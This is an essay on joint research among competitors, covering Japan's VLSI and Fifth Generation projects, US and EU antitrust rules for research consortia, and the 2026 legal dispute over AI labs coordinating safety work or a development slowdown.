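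Some company insiders deny that the project succeeded. In the "contrarian view" that Sigurdson reports, only the equipment makers benefited. The chip companies joined because the government was offering money, and their business departments took little interest in the joint laboratory. The project also served the makers of large computers and excluded consumer electronics firms such as Sharp and Matsushita. The critics say it therefore concentrated on memory chips and neglected software, microprocessors and other logic chips, which later became more important.

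The critics are probably right about the narrow focus, but the claim that chipmakers gained nothing is hard to believe. Tani asked colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric who had taken part, and they all called the project a success. They gave two main reasons. The first was money. Junior managers on the project could approve machines costing over 100 million yen, while the company's board normally had to approve anything above 10 million. The second was that participants learned how far ahead their rivals were and what they were working on. An engineer from one company would casually mention the solution to a problem that was still troubling another.

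Mitsubishi was considered one of the weaker of the five companies, so it had the most to learn, and its engineers may not be typical. Their account still raises a problem for Tarui's rule. He had promised the companies that they wouldn't need to bring their know-how, but their engineers brought some of it anyway, and participants remembered this as one of the main benefits.

### The American complaint

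American chipmakers saw the project as "targeting", in which a government picks an industry and helps its firms take over export markets. In November 1977 the head of Fairchild, a leading American chipmaker, called it the biggest problem in the chip trade between the two countries and said that American firms could not win against a whole country. Other critics objected to the subsidy and to the association's refusal to open its patents. In January 1980 MITI promised to license the patents to American companies.

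Tarui thinks secrecy made the dispute worse. The association announced its results in the Japanese press, where foreigners could not ask questions. When the organisers of a major engineering conference in Washington invited him to describe the joint laboratory in December 1977, he asked the association for permission, arguing that the laboratory did only basic work on a tenth of the budget and that he could discuss it without revealing the companies' applied research. The association refused, so he spoke about published Japanese research instead, to an audience of about 600. He believes a tour would have reassured American reporters by showing them how small the laboratory was.

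The joint laboratory was small because most of the work, and most of the public money, was in the company groups, which were developing technology for their own chips. American competitors had more reason to worry about those groups than about shared research on wafers, so the laboratory's small size might have reassured them for the wrong reason. But the whole project spent about $72 million a year, and the head of Texas Instruments said that his company could afford to spend that much by itself and was doing so.

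The complaint had lasting effects. A planned second stage never happened, partly because of American pressure and partly because electron beams were less needed by then. According to Tarui, MITI started no comparable chip project for 16 years. When Japanese chipmakers declined in the 1990s, officials launched a series of consortia modeled on the VLSI project (Fujimura, *Semiconductor Consortia in Japan*, 2009). American officials and chipmakers had already copied the project with Sematech, which also came to concentrate on equipment suppliers.

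### Where to draw the line

The VLSI project suggests three tests for whether rivals can share a piece of research: how far it is from a product, whether the firms depend on common suppliers for it, and how easily they can separate the results from their other knowledge. Wafer research did well on all three tests, chip design failed all three, and most research falls somewhere in between.

Rivals can share research more easily if it won't affect sales for several years, but that lead time differs between firms. Something that Mitsubishi hoped to learn might already have been routine at Toshiba, so discussing it could have leaked Toshiba's knowledge to a competitor. The lead time also gets shorter as the research advances. Steppers were a research topic when the joint laboratory opened, and Nikon was selling one by 1980. Yoshiyuki Takeishi, the head of Toshiba's chip research, spent two years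 on loan to the laboratory, then returned and helped Toshiba beat its rivals to the one-megabit chip.

Moving the work further from the product also has a drawback, since nobody can be sure it will be needed, as the electron-beam machines showed. Japan's next joint laboratories still went in this direction. The Optoelectronics Joint Research Laboratory (1981–1986), which worked on chips that combine electronics with light, had a more distant goal. According to the National Academies Press, participants found that cooperation deepened as goals became longer-term, and that companies valued the work because it was too risky to do alone. But the participants also said there was no easy way to tell how effective it had been.

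**Common suppliers.** This test fails when a member is also a supplier. Hitachi was the world's sixth-largest maker of chip equipment by 1990, so its interests in joint equipment research differed from NEC's. The test also fails for a government that wants to favour its own chipmakers, because suppliers can sell abroad. Tarui now describes memory chips as a business anyone can enter by buying the right machines, and expects the machines to remain profitable for longer than the chips. Research through common suppliers can therefore help an industry's members in the short run but make it easier for newcomers to compete with them later.

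Companies can share a wafer specification or a machine without giving away the know-how behind it, but they can't share a production process that way because each step depends on the others. Even the wafer research was less separable than it looked, because warping depended on how a chipmaker heated its wafers and affected patterning and device-making. Sakakibara writes that the joint laboratory deliberately chose topics like this because they made all six groups talk to one another. If a consortium allowed only cleanly separable work, its members would give away less know-how but learn less from each other.

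The members can't agree at the start on a rule that will cover all this. The VLSI association's simple remedy was to close the joint laboratory on schedule in March 1980 and divide its equipment among the companies. The two groups continued working on production processes until 1986. The fixed end date also made it easier for the companies to lend good engineers, since they knew when they would get them back.

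The consortia of the 1990s handled the problem by transferring work from one consortium to another. When ASET passed its lithography and electron-beam techniques to Selete, which the chipmakers funded themselves, the companies could reconsider what they were still willing to share.

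## How antitrust law treats joint research by competitors

When American computer companies planned their own joint laboratory in 1982, they risked lawsuits from customers or competitors, which Japanese companies hardly had to worry about. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law since 1890, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices, dividing up customers or limiting output, as illegal per se, which means the firms lose no matter how good their reasons were. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason.

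Joint research would probably have come under the rule of reason. The Justice Department took that view in a 1980 guide and had rarely challenged joint research. But its views didn't bind the courts, and a judge might have seen a shared laboratory as an agreement to stop competing in research.

A plaintiff who proves injury from an antitrust violation collects three times the damage (treble damages) plus lawyers' fees. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled in *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* that a defendant who pays can't make the other violators contribute. If a consortium of ten firms did $50 million of harm, one member could end up paying all $150 million in damages.

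American companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a jointly owned research company, because they feared Japan's Fifth Generation project. William Norris, the head of the computer maker Control Data, brought them together. No government convened it. The Justice Department let MCC go ahead but reserved the right to examine its projects later, and private plaintiffs remained free to sue. MCC lobbied for protection, and in October 1984 Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act.

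### What the Act protects

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, as the law is now called, requires courts in both federal and state antitrust cases to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason rather than treat them as illegal per se. It does not exempt the ventures from antitrust law. Courts must consider a venture's effects on competition in research and development as well as in products. A plaintiff can therefore object that a consortium has left nobody outside it to try a different approach, even if its members have nothing to sell yet. Courts must also consider worldwide capacity where appropriate, which helps firms that dominate their home market but have strong foreign rivals.

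Members can reduce the damages they might owe in an antitrust suit by notifying the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They must disclose who they are and what the venture is for within 90 days of signing a written agreement. Within 30 days of receiving the filing, one of the agencies publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, that names the members and describes the work in general terms. The rest of the filing stays confidential. The agencies don't approve the venture, and they can still sue to stop it.

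After notification, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus interest and lawyers' fees. In the example above, the $150 million falls to $50 million before interest. Interest can run from the date of the injury, so eight years of simple interest at 5% would raise that to $70 million. The limit applies only to conduct within the scope of the notification, so a consortium that describes its work too narrowly may lose the protection when its research goes beyond that description. The consortium must also report any change in membership within 90 days.

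The Act also lets a research venture that defeats an antitrust claim recover its attorneys' fees if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith. In an ordinary antitrust case, only a winning plaintiff recovers its fees. The Act's fee rule and the rule of reason apply even to ventures that never notified the government.

Congress left several kinds of conduct outside the definition of a joint venture:

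- exchanging information about prices, costs, sales or marketing that the venture doesn't reasonably need
- dividing a market among competitors
- restricting what members produce or sell outside the venture
- restricting members' other research, or the sale and licensing of inventions they made elsewhere, unless this is reasonably necessary to stop someone misusing secrets from the venture

Conduct that the Act doesn't protect isn't automatically illegal, but it is subject to ordinary antitrust law, under which plaintiffs can seek treble damages and a court may hold the conduct illegal per se. Some useful activities are near the limit of the Act's protection. Sematech's members, for example, compared their electricity costs in an anonymous table. Anonymity makes it harder to use such data to fix prices, but under the Act the members would still need to show that their joint work reasonably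 required sharing it.

For AI, the Act's most important exclusion concerns research that members do outside the consortium. Members can agree on what they will research together, but the Act doesn't protect a promise to limit the research each does alone.

### Production and standards

In 1993 Congress extended the Act to joint production, so that it could cover a venture like the failed memory-chip maker U.S. Memories, but added conditions that it hadn't placed on research. To qualify for single damages, a production venture must have its main factories in the United States, and the firms that control it must be American or come from countries that treat American firms equally well in such ventures. A venture that uses existing factories must make a new product or use a new technology in them.

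A 2004 amendment extended the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to organisations that write voluntary technical standards. To qualify, an organisation needs open procedures, a balance of interests, consensus, and a way to appeal. It can then limit its liability to actual damages by notifying the antitrust agencies. The companies that take part get no such protection, because the amendment left their legal position unchanged, according to a note in the U.S. Code. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have planned might therefore qualify while the labs remained liable for treble damages.

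### Japan and Europe

Japan's research association law of 1961, which the VLSI companies used, gave rivals tax benefits and a legal form for joint research. Protection from lawsuits mattered less because private antitrust cases were rare in Japan.

The European Commission exempts whole categories of research agreement in advance. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes its reasoning that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. Under the Commission's 2023 regulation, competitors qualify if their combined share of the relevant markets is at most 25% and all of them get access to the final results. While the joint work lasts, they may agree not to research the same subject separately, an agreement the US Act normally wouldn't protect. They cannot restrict each other's research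 in unrelated fields or, with some exceptions, limit output.

The leading AI labs together would probably exceed the 25% limit in some markets. An agreement above the limit can still be legal, but the firms have to judge this themselves, because in 2004 the EU abolished the procedure for requesting an individual exemption. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed an American waiver in September 2026, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe had no authority to which firms could apply for one.

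### American guidance since 2024

The US agencies' 2000 guidelines used to give firms some reassurance through "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies would not ordinarily challenge. One zone covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. A consortium of all the leading firms in an industry would usually have fallen outside this zone, but a smaller one could have relied on it.

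In 2023 the FTC and DOJ withdrew their safe harbours for exchanging information, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes. In December 2024 they also withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration among competitors. They said the guidelines took no account of technologies such as AI and pricing algorithms, and might protect conduct that the statutes didn't, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). The FTC voted 3–2 to withdraw them. Baker McKenzie's *DOJ and FTC Withdraw Competitor Collaboration Guidance* reports that the two Republican commissioners objected to the timing, just before a change of administration.

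In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public whether they should write new guidance and what it should cover, according to a law firm's alert, *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). They were still working on it in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the guidance should address. Meanwhile, companies can look to the 1984 Act and past court cases, and can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter or the FTC for an advisory opinion on a particular plan.

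New guidelines would help, but they would only describe how two agencies intend to enforce the law. Customers, competitors and state governments could still sue, as they could after the Justice Department cleared MCC.

### When carmakers cooperated on cleaner cars

A case from the car industry shows why courts and regulators are suspicious of rivals that cooperate on safety. From the 1950s, American carmakers worked together on devices to reduce smog and shared the patents royalty-free. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing the devices and to install them only on agreed dates.

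The carmakers had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust devices before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from independent suppliers, and this approval made exhaust devices compulsory on the 1966 models. The carmakers then fitted their own devices to those models.

They settled in October 1969 through a consent decree, a court order that the parties accept without a trial, and admitted no wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to hold back the devices and from exchanging confidential information about them. The carmakers also had to license their existing patents on the devices free to anyone who asked.

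The government never proved its case against the carmakers, but their incentives make it believable. A company has less reason to develop improvements if it shares them all with its rivals for free, as in Kamien, Muller and Zang's model. Drivers also had little reason to pay extra for cleaner air that everyone would breathe, so the carmakers would all have benefited from an agreement to spend less on pollution controls.

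The European Commission had stronger evidence in its case, because the companies admitted taking part. In July 2021 it found that Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche had colluded between 2009 and 2014 over a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. At regular technical meetings they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. The Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million in total. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

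This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for limiting technical development, with no price fixing. The Commission also told the companies that some of their cooperation raised no concerns, including a standard opening for filling the tank and joint work on software to control the dose. The same engineers could therefore do both legal and illegal work in one series of meetings.

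Much of the benefit of AI safety, like that of clean exhaust, goes to people who aren't customers. If labs were free to agree on safety, they could agree to do more of it, but they could also agree on how little testing was enough. An antitrust exemption for anything the labs called "safety cooperation" would protect both kinds of agreement.

### The 2026 dispute over AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He wrote that government mediation would help and that certain safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. OpenAI head Sam Altman backed the call for restraint the same day. Two days later he said that OpenAI didn't intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google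 DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. He compared the collaboration to airlines helping one another on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). They want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers.

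The complaint contains no leaked documents and doesn't dispute that the safety concerns are sincere. It argues that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance. It also cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was risky. If courts accept such requests as evidence, companies will have a reason not to ask whether a plan is legal.

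The plaintiffs have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Saying in public that everyone should slow down is not a promise to do so, and a lab that slows down on its own breaks no antitrust law, even if it expects others to follow. The joint work Lehane described might be safety research that doesn't limit anyone's products. The plaintiffs also have to show that subscribers lost something, for instance that they paid the same price for a worse model than they would otherwise have had, which will be hard to measure. But their case will look much stronger if they find evidence that the labs exchanged promises about when to release models.

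Congress had already considered a narrower solution, proposed by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. In September, Claims Journal rated the odds of Congress passing any AI proposal before the end of 2026 as slim. A Lawfare article suggested the existing antitrust exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks as a model for AI. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) also supported a bill to protect legitimate joint work on AI security.

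AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in AI development, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline suggests, the administration thought the companies wanted protection from competitors. FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted that companies were sincere in asking for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions, according to *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Critics of corporate power had similar suspicions. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, called the request "a ruse" and proposed a structure for safety talks instead.

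The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the question to its panel of antitrust experts in November. Most of those quoted in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that some industries had used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another had little confidence in the current agencies but expected Congress to do worse. The Chamber did not publish a count of the answers, so they are a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view is.

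Some of this disagreement arises because people are discussing different kinds of agreements. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Such work could be legal even if a coordinated slowdown is not.

### Sharing research and agreeing to slow down

The most important precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price before a customer had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under the rule of reason, defendants can argue that an agreement helps competition on balance, but not that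 competition itself is bad for the public.

An agreement to share safety research can pass this test. Suppose three labs jointly develop a method for detecting whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. Each lab gets a better method for less money and then decides alone what to do with its own models. The labs can argue that the agreement benefits competition by improving products and reducing duplicated work. If they register the project under the 1984 Act, they also avoid treble damages for conduct within the project's registered scope. A court could still object if the labs shared release dates or prices when the research didn't require it, or if the joint project replaced competing safety research that would have produced better results.

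Suppose the same labs promise not to release a stronger model until all of them have solved some safety problem. They argue that competition pushes them to release models too early, which is very close to the engineers' argument. Calling the agreement a research consortium wouldn't help, because the Act doesn't cover restrictions on members' other research and production. A court might even treat the agreement as a limit on output and condemn it per se.

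In reply, the labs could cite *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), which suggests that courts might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who aren't parties to any sale. They could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court declined to condemn limits on televised college football per se because a sports league can't exist without some agreements between its teams. But the Court still struck the limits down under the rule of reason, and the comparison with AI is weak because labs can and do sell models without agreeing on when to release them. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), another college sports case, the Court said that defendants who want special treatment for important social goals should ask Congress.

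Common safety standards are harder to classify, because labs that agree on a test and agree not to release any model that fails it are both improving a product and limiting output. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted that private safety standards can help competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps out members' commercial bias. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wires, had packed a meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code. An AI standard would look more defensible if outside experts set the threshold than if the largest labs chose one that only they could afford to meet.

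Felstead applies antitrust law to four versions of a pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In their scheme, labs test models for dangerous abilities and stop some of their work when a model fails a test.

| Version | What each lab promises | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Nothing; it decides alone, under public pressure | Low |
| Pausing agreement | To tell the other labs if its model fails, and to pause if any lab's model does | High; a court may condemn it per se |
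| Shared auditor | To pause if an auditor that all the labs use reports a failure, even at another lab | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still substantial |
| Legal requirement | Nothing; the law orders the pause | None from obeying the law |

Using an auditor doesn't remove the problem, because one lab's failed test still stops another lab's work. Felstead suggests the auditor might qualify as a standards organisation. The 2004 amendment would then protect the auditor, but not the labs.

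A pause is more likely to work if the labs make firm commitments, check on one another and punish anyone who breaks the agreement. But these features also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an agreement exists. A voluntary pause is legally safer, but each lab has to trust that its rivals will stop too. If Congress ordered the pause, the labs could have firm rules without agreeing on them among themselves. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution, but the least likely in the near term.

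## Who does the research: the Fifth Generation Computer project

Even when companies may legally do research together, a consortium with a fixed end date has trouble hiring researchers. This was especially true in Japan in 1982, where large companies expected their engineers to stay until retirement. Few good engineers would have left such a job for an institute that was due to close in ten years.

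In 1982 MITI created the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo to build parallel computers for logical reasoning, using researchers seconded from eight electronics companies. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, consider secondment an effective way to deal with the limited mobility of Japanese researchers, but doubt that the project can be a model for others.

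The VLSI project also borrowed researchers, but only a ninth of its staff worked in its joint laboratory. At ICOT, most research took place in common laboratories, so the Fifth Generation project is a better test of secondment. It is still an imperfect test, because the borrowed researchers all worked on one very risky idea.

### The bet on logic

An ordinary program lists steps for the computer to carry out. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. For example, given the facts that Aiko is Ben's parent and Ben is Chie's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Chie's grandparent without being given the steps for finding the answer.

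The project's planners wanted computers that could reason like this from large stores of knowledge. Most computers at the time had a single processor, which carried out one instruction after another. The planners wanted a parallel machine, with about a thousand processors working on parts of a problem at once. Its target speed was at least 100 million inferences a second, where an inference is roughly one use of a rule.

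According to the Japanese history extracted in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), the planners settled on this design after more than a hundred committee meetings between 1979 and 1981. They had also discussed supercomputers and high-performance workstations. Their plan made a logic language the boundary between hardware and software. Some researchers would build processors to run the language quickly, and others would write all the software in it, including the operating system. This let people from several companies work separately and still produce parts that fitted together. But if the language was a mistake, the work on both sides would suffer.

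ICOT started with Prolog, an existing logic language, but it turned out to be badly suited to parallel work. A researcher named Ueda then designed a simpler parallel language, which became the core of ICOT's own language, KL1. Haridi and Sundstrom write in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project* that much of ICOT's early research was based on Prolog and that ICOT couldn't use it effectively after the switch. Researchers at their institute in Sweden showed how to combine the two kinds of language, but too late for the project to benefit.

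| Stage | Fiscal years | Budget (billion yen) | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | 8 | Basic technology, including a one-processor workstation for logic programs, the PSI |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | 22 | Groups of PSI processors working in parallel, and software for them |
| Final | 1989–1992 | 25 | Full parallel machines, their operating system and trial applications |

Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the project's total cost at 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million. MITI paid all of it. This sum covers eleven years, not the ten often given for the project, because MITI added a year to the final stage for evaluation and improvements.

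### Eight reluctant lenders

The eight companies were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Matsushita, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC, Oki, Sharp and Toshiba. ICOT had 50 researchers at the start and 90 in 1989, according to Cusumano's *Japanese Cooperative R&D Projects in Software Technology* (1989). Ishikawa describes the staff as about 100 young engineers. Loans normally lasted about four years.

MITI had hoped the companies would pay part of the cost. They refused, and the budget came to about half of what MITI had proposed. Hitachi's president agreed to head the venture, but the companies would lend researchers only at the government's expense. According to Cusumano, only Mitsubishi Electric, which had agreed to build the hardware, showed much enthusiasm.

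The companies were reluctant to contribute partly because the research was risky and had no immediate commercial use. Cusumano thinks the joint laboratories probably put them off too. Strict common targets made it hard for a company to spend the money on its own research or to get ahead of the others in using the results. In the VLSI project, most of the public money had gone to laboratories that the companies ran themselves. The Fifth Generation project shared more, so it offered each company less of an advantage over its rivals. Kamien, Muller and Zang's model predicts this reluctance when firms share everything and each chooses its own contribution.

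Even with MITI paying, a company that expected little from the joint research had good reason to free ride by keeping its best engineers for its own projects. This happened at MCC, the American consortium, where members didn't always send their best researchers. MCC's managers therefore hired their own, and by 1988 only about 30% of its researchers came from member companies. The managers then had to keep persuading the companies that owned MCC that its work was valuable, and those companies had to make an extra effort to bring the results into their own businesses.

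ICOT seems to have done better. Tick, who had worked at IBM and the research institute SRI before spending a year at ICOT, thought its research environment was as good as theirs (*ICOT Evaluation Report*, 1992). American experts who reviewed the project's work up to 1987 called its software design "superb". Perhaps the companies were more generous than their incentives suggest. The youth of ICOT's researchers may also have helped, because a company can usually spare a promising junior engineer more easily than a senior one who runs a product line.

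ICOT also had a committed director, Kazuhiro Fuchi. According to Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), Fuchi had seen logic as a basis for all of computing since at least 1979 and had an enormous influence on the project's success. His conviction probably helped hold together a staff whose employers were mostly indifferent, but it also made him unlikely to question the project's bet on logic.

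### Away from the company and back

An engineer who joined ICOT in 1982 for four years would have left in 1986, midway through the second stage. By then ICOT had a workstation for logic programs, but the full parallel machines were years away. Someone else would have had to learn the engineer's work before continuing it.

Haridi and Sundstrom think this conflict between the research and the companies is unavoidable. Research goes better if the trained people stay, but companies benefit when those people return with what they have learned. ICOT compromised by keeping most of its key people beyond their assigned period while some others left on schedule. This helped the research but delayed the return of the most knowledgeable people to their companies.

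At ICOT, the engineers made contacts that their companies seldom offered. According to Tick, they worked beside engineers from rival firms, met university professors in working groups, and exchanged email with researchers abroad. ICOT encouraged them to publish. It produced an unusually high proportion of PhDs for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its researchers became professors at major universities.

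The contacts and publications also made it easier for engineers to leave their employers. The employers wanted technology they could use, while ICOT valued papers and presentations, which gave engineers a reputation outside their companies. Tick reports that several ICOT members moved to other companies or to universities, and he thinks this surprised some of the employers. He welcomed it as part of a wider move away from lifetime employment. The country probably gained, since the knowledge stayed in use. But a company that lost an engineer this way would presumably choose more carefully whom to lend next time.

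An engineer who did return had to bring the technology back, because ICOT did not license commercial products. Some of the skills were useful. In several of ICOT's machines, groups of processors kept their own copies of shared data, and the designers had to keep the copies consistent. Successful commercial parallel computers worked in a similar way, so Haridi and Sundstrom expected this experience to be valuable. Fujitsu used Prolog in a tool that searched a library of old programs for one that did a particular job, even if its description used different words from the search.

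The software was harder for engineers to take back to their companies, because most of it ran only on ICOT's special machines, while the companies sold ordinary computers. Mitsubishi's PSI workstations reached many Japanese laboratories, but few researchers outside ICOT's projects seemed to use them. A returning engineer could therefore explain a program to colleagues but often could not run it on the company's own products.

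No one at the company had asked for the program either. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose own logic language had influenced ICOT's, complained that researchers had developed the applications in an artificial setting. He thought that applications should be developed by the people who needed them, where they needed them. ICOT's applications showed that its approach was practical, but not that it was better than the alternatives.

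### What the evaluators wrote in 1992

In June 1992 several foreign researchers, most of them sympathetic to the project, reported on it at an evaluation workshop in Japan. Shapiro compared the event to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, with one logic programmer after another standing up to praise ICOT and ask MITI to keep it open. He agreed with them. Because most of the researchers favored the project, their praise needs some discounting, but their criticisms are fairly strong evidence.

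Bibel called the project an outstanding success, though he admitted that readers might consider him biased because he had shared Fuchi's vision from the beginning. ICOT had met its speed target of 100 million inferences a second, and its researchers had written an operating system of about 133,000 lines in a logic language, which many computer scientists had thought unsuitable for the purpose. He also thought that foreign scientists now treated their Japanese colleagues as equals, which they had rarely done before.

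He particularly emphasized training, saying that hundreds of young researchers in companies and universities had learned the state of the art through the project. That number is plausible. If ICOT had 75 researchers on average and each stayed four years, about 200 would have passed through in eleven years, and others took part from outside. But if the project trained 200 people, it cost about $2 million per person, so training alone is a poor justification for it.

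Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero". He thought it was unfair to judge basic research by that measure so soon, and he expected the impact to be large in the long run.

Haridi and Sundstrom also praised the technical results, which they thought exceeded what anyone could expect from temporary staff with a fixed deadline. Their main complaint was that most of ICOT's software ran on proprietary hardware, which kept researchers elsewhere from using it. ICOT therefore missed the criticism and corrections that outside users would have supplied. It lent some machines to other institutes, but the institutes didn't use them effectively. MITI had just decided to give the software away, and Haridi and Sundstrom thought it should have done so earlier. According to Shapiro, everyone at the workshop seemed to agree that the special machines had reduced the software's impact.

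The project influenced how other governments organised research. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, credits it with prompting the European Commission's ESPRIT programme and Britain's Alvey programme. Joint precompetitive research by companies and universities then became the usual form of government-funded computing research in Europe. The governments chose this form because the Japanese plan impressed them, years before anyone could see the project's results.

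### Why ordinary computers caught up

In 1982 researchers around the world were building special machines for AI, so ICOT's decision to do the same was reasonable. From about 1985 those researchers moved to general-purpose computers.

Bibel attributed the problem to timing. Suppose a special design makes a computer four times as fast as a standard one of the same age, while standard processors double in speed every 18 months. If the special computer takes three years to design and build, its advantage has gone by the time it runs its first program. Makers of standard processors could also spend more on each new design, because they had many more customers.

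In 1982, the companies that built ICOT's machines also had little experience designing microprocessors. Tick thought it was fair to accuse ICOT of naively trying to leapfrog the standard chips, which became faster every year. Building the machines taught the companies something about processor design, but he added that they could presumably have learned it from a more conventional project.

Haridi and Sundstrom suggested a cheaper route. ICOT could have worked out what small additions a standard chip needed to run logic programs well, such as a few extra bits to label each piece of data with its type. The companies might then have included these in chips they already planned to sell. ICOT wasn't flexible enough to do this, and they thought the way the project was organised might be the reason. They would have preferred to see the results of each stage before setting the goals of the next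 and deciding whether to fund it. ICOT did have three stages, and MITI had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year, but the main goals stayed the same. The last four years went mostly into building prototypes of what the researchers had already envisioned.

Bibel disagreed. He admired the project for keeping its long-range goals, and argued that nobody could have demonstrated the approach before the machines and basic software were finished. His argument has some merit, since a half-built parallel computer can't prove much. But ICOT could have kept its language and given up its special processors. It began doing so in 1993, about eight years after the rest of the field had started to change direction, with a two-year follow-on project that moved the software to standard machines running Unix.

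### Was it a failure?

The New York Times reported in June 1992 that the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted (reproduced in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). Fuchi told the newspaper that ten years earlier people had criticised the project as reckless, and now were criticising it for failing to reach such grand goals.

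Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was meant to do basic research that would benefit the whole world, not to make Japanese industry more competitive. By that standard, giving away the software was a success and the lack of products hardly matters. But MITI had originally asked the companies for money, and companies don't usually pay for research unless they expect to benefit from it themselves.

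Others have defended the project as ahead of its time, which is true of its parallel processing. The largest AI systems now run on thousands of specialised processors at once, so Bibel was partly right to expect that special machines would eventually matter. But those processors run neural networks, which learn from examples instead of reasoning from rules people have written. Cusumano, summarising the American review of 1987, lists neural networks among the promising areas that ICOT didn't directly address. The project relied mainly on logic programming, which has not produced the hoped-for results even after more than thirty years.

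### Separating the staffing from the bet

Secondment did not cause the problem with the special machines. Permanent employees working to the same plan would also have written software that few outsiders could run. The training and the contacts between companies had little to do with the choice of logic, since ICOT would probably have produced them with a different research subject. Interrupted work and engineers changing employers were drawbacks of secondment, though ICOT reduced the interruptions by keeping its key people longer.

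It is harder to explain why the companies made so little use of the results, but a comparison with the VLSI project helps. When Toshiba's Takeishi returned from that project's joint laboratory, his company already made memory chips and could use what he had learned. The VLSI companies also had hundreds of engineers working on related problems in their own group laboratories. ICOT's researchers brought knowledge back too, but their companies had no business in logic machines and so had little reason to want it.

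Any consortium that a government plans centrally risks committing to a single approach. Treleaven considered the Fifth Generation plan the most valuable part of the project, because it gathered the best available information and built a consensus among Japan's experts. Such a consensus is hard to revise. The companies had no money of their own at stake, so they had less reason to demand a change, and the outside experts who advised MITI in 1992 were mostly logic programmers.

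The VLSI laboratory had partly protected itself by building three different electron-beam machines while suppliers improved the optical ones. ICOT's partners also built several versions of the parallel machine, but all of them were designed to run KL1, so the project had no alternative to the language, which was a larger risk than the hardware.

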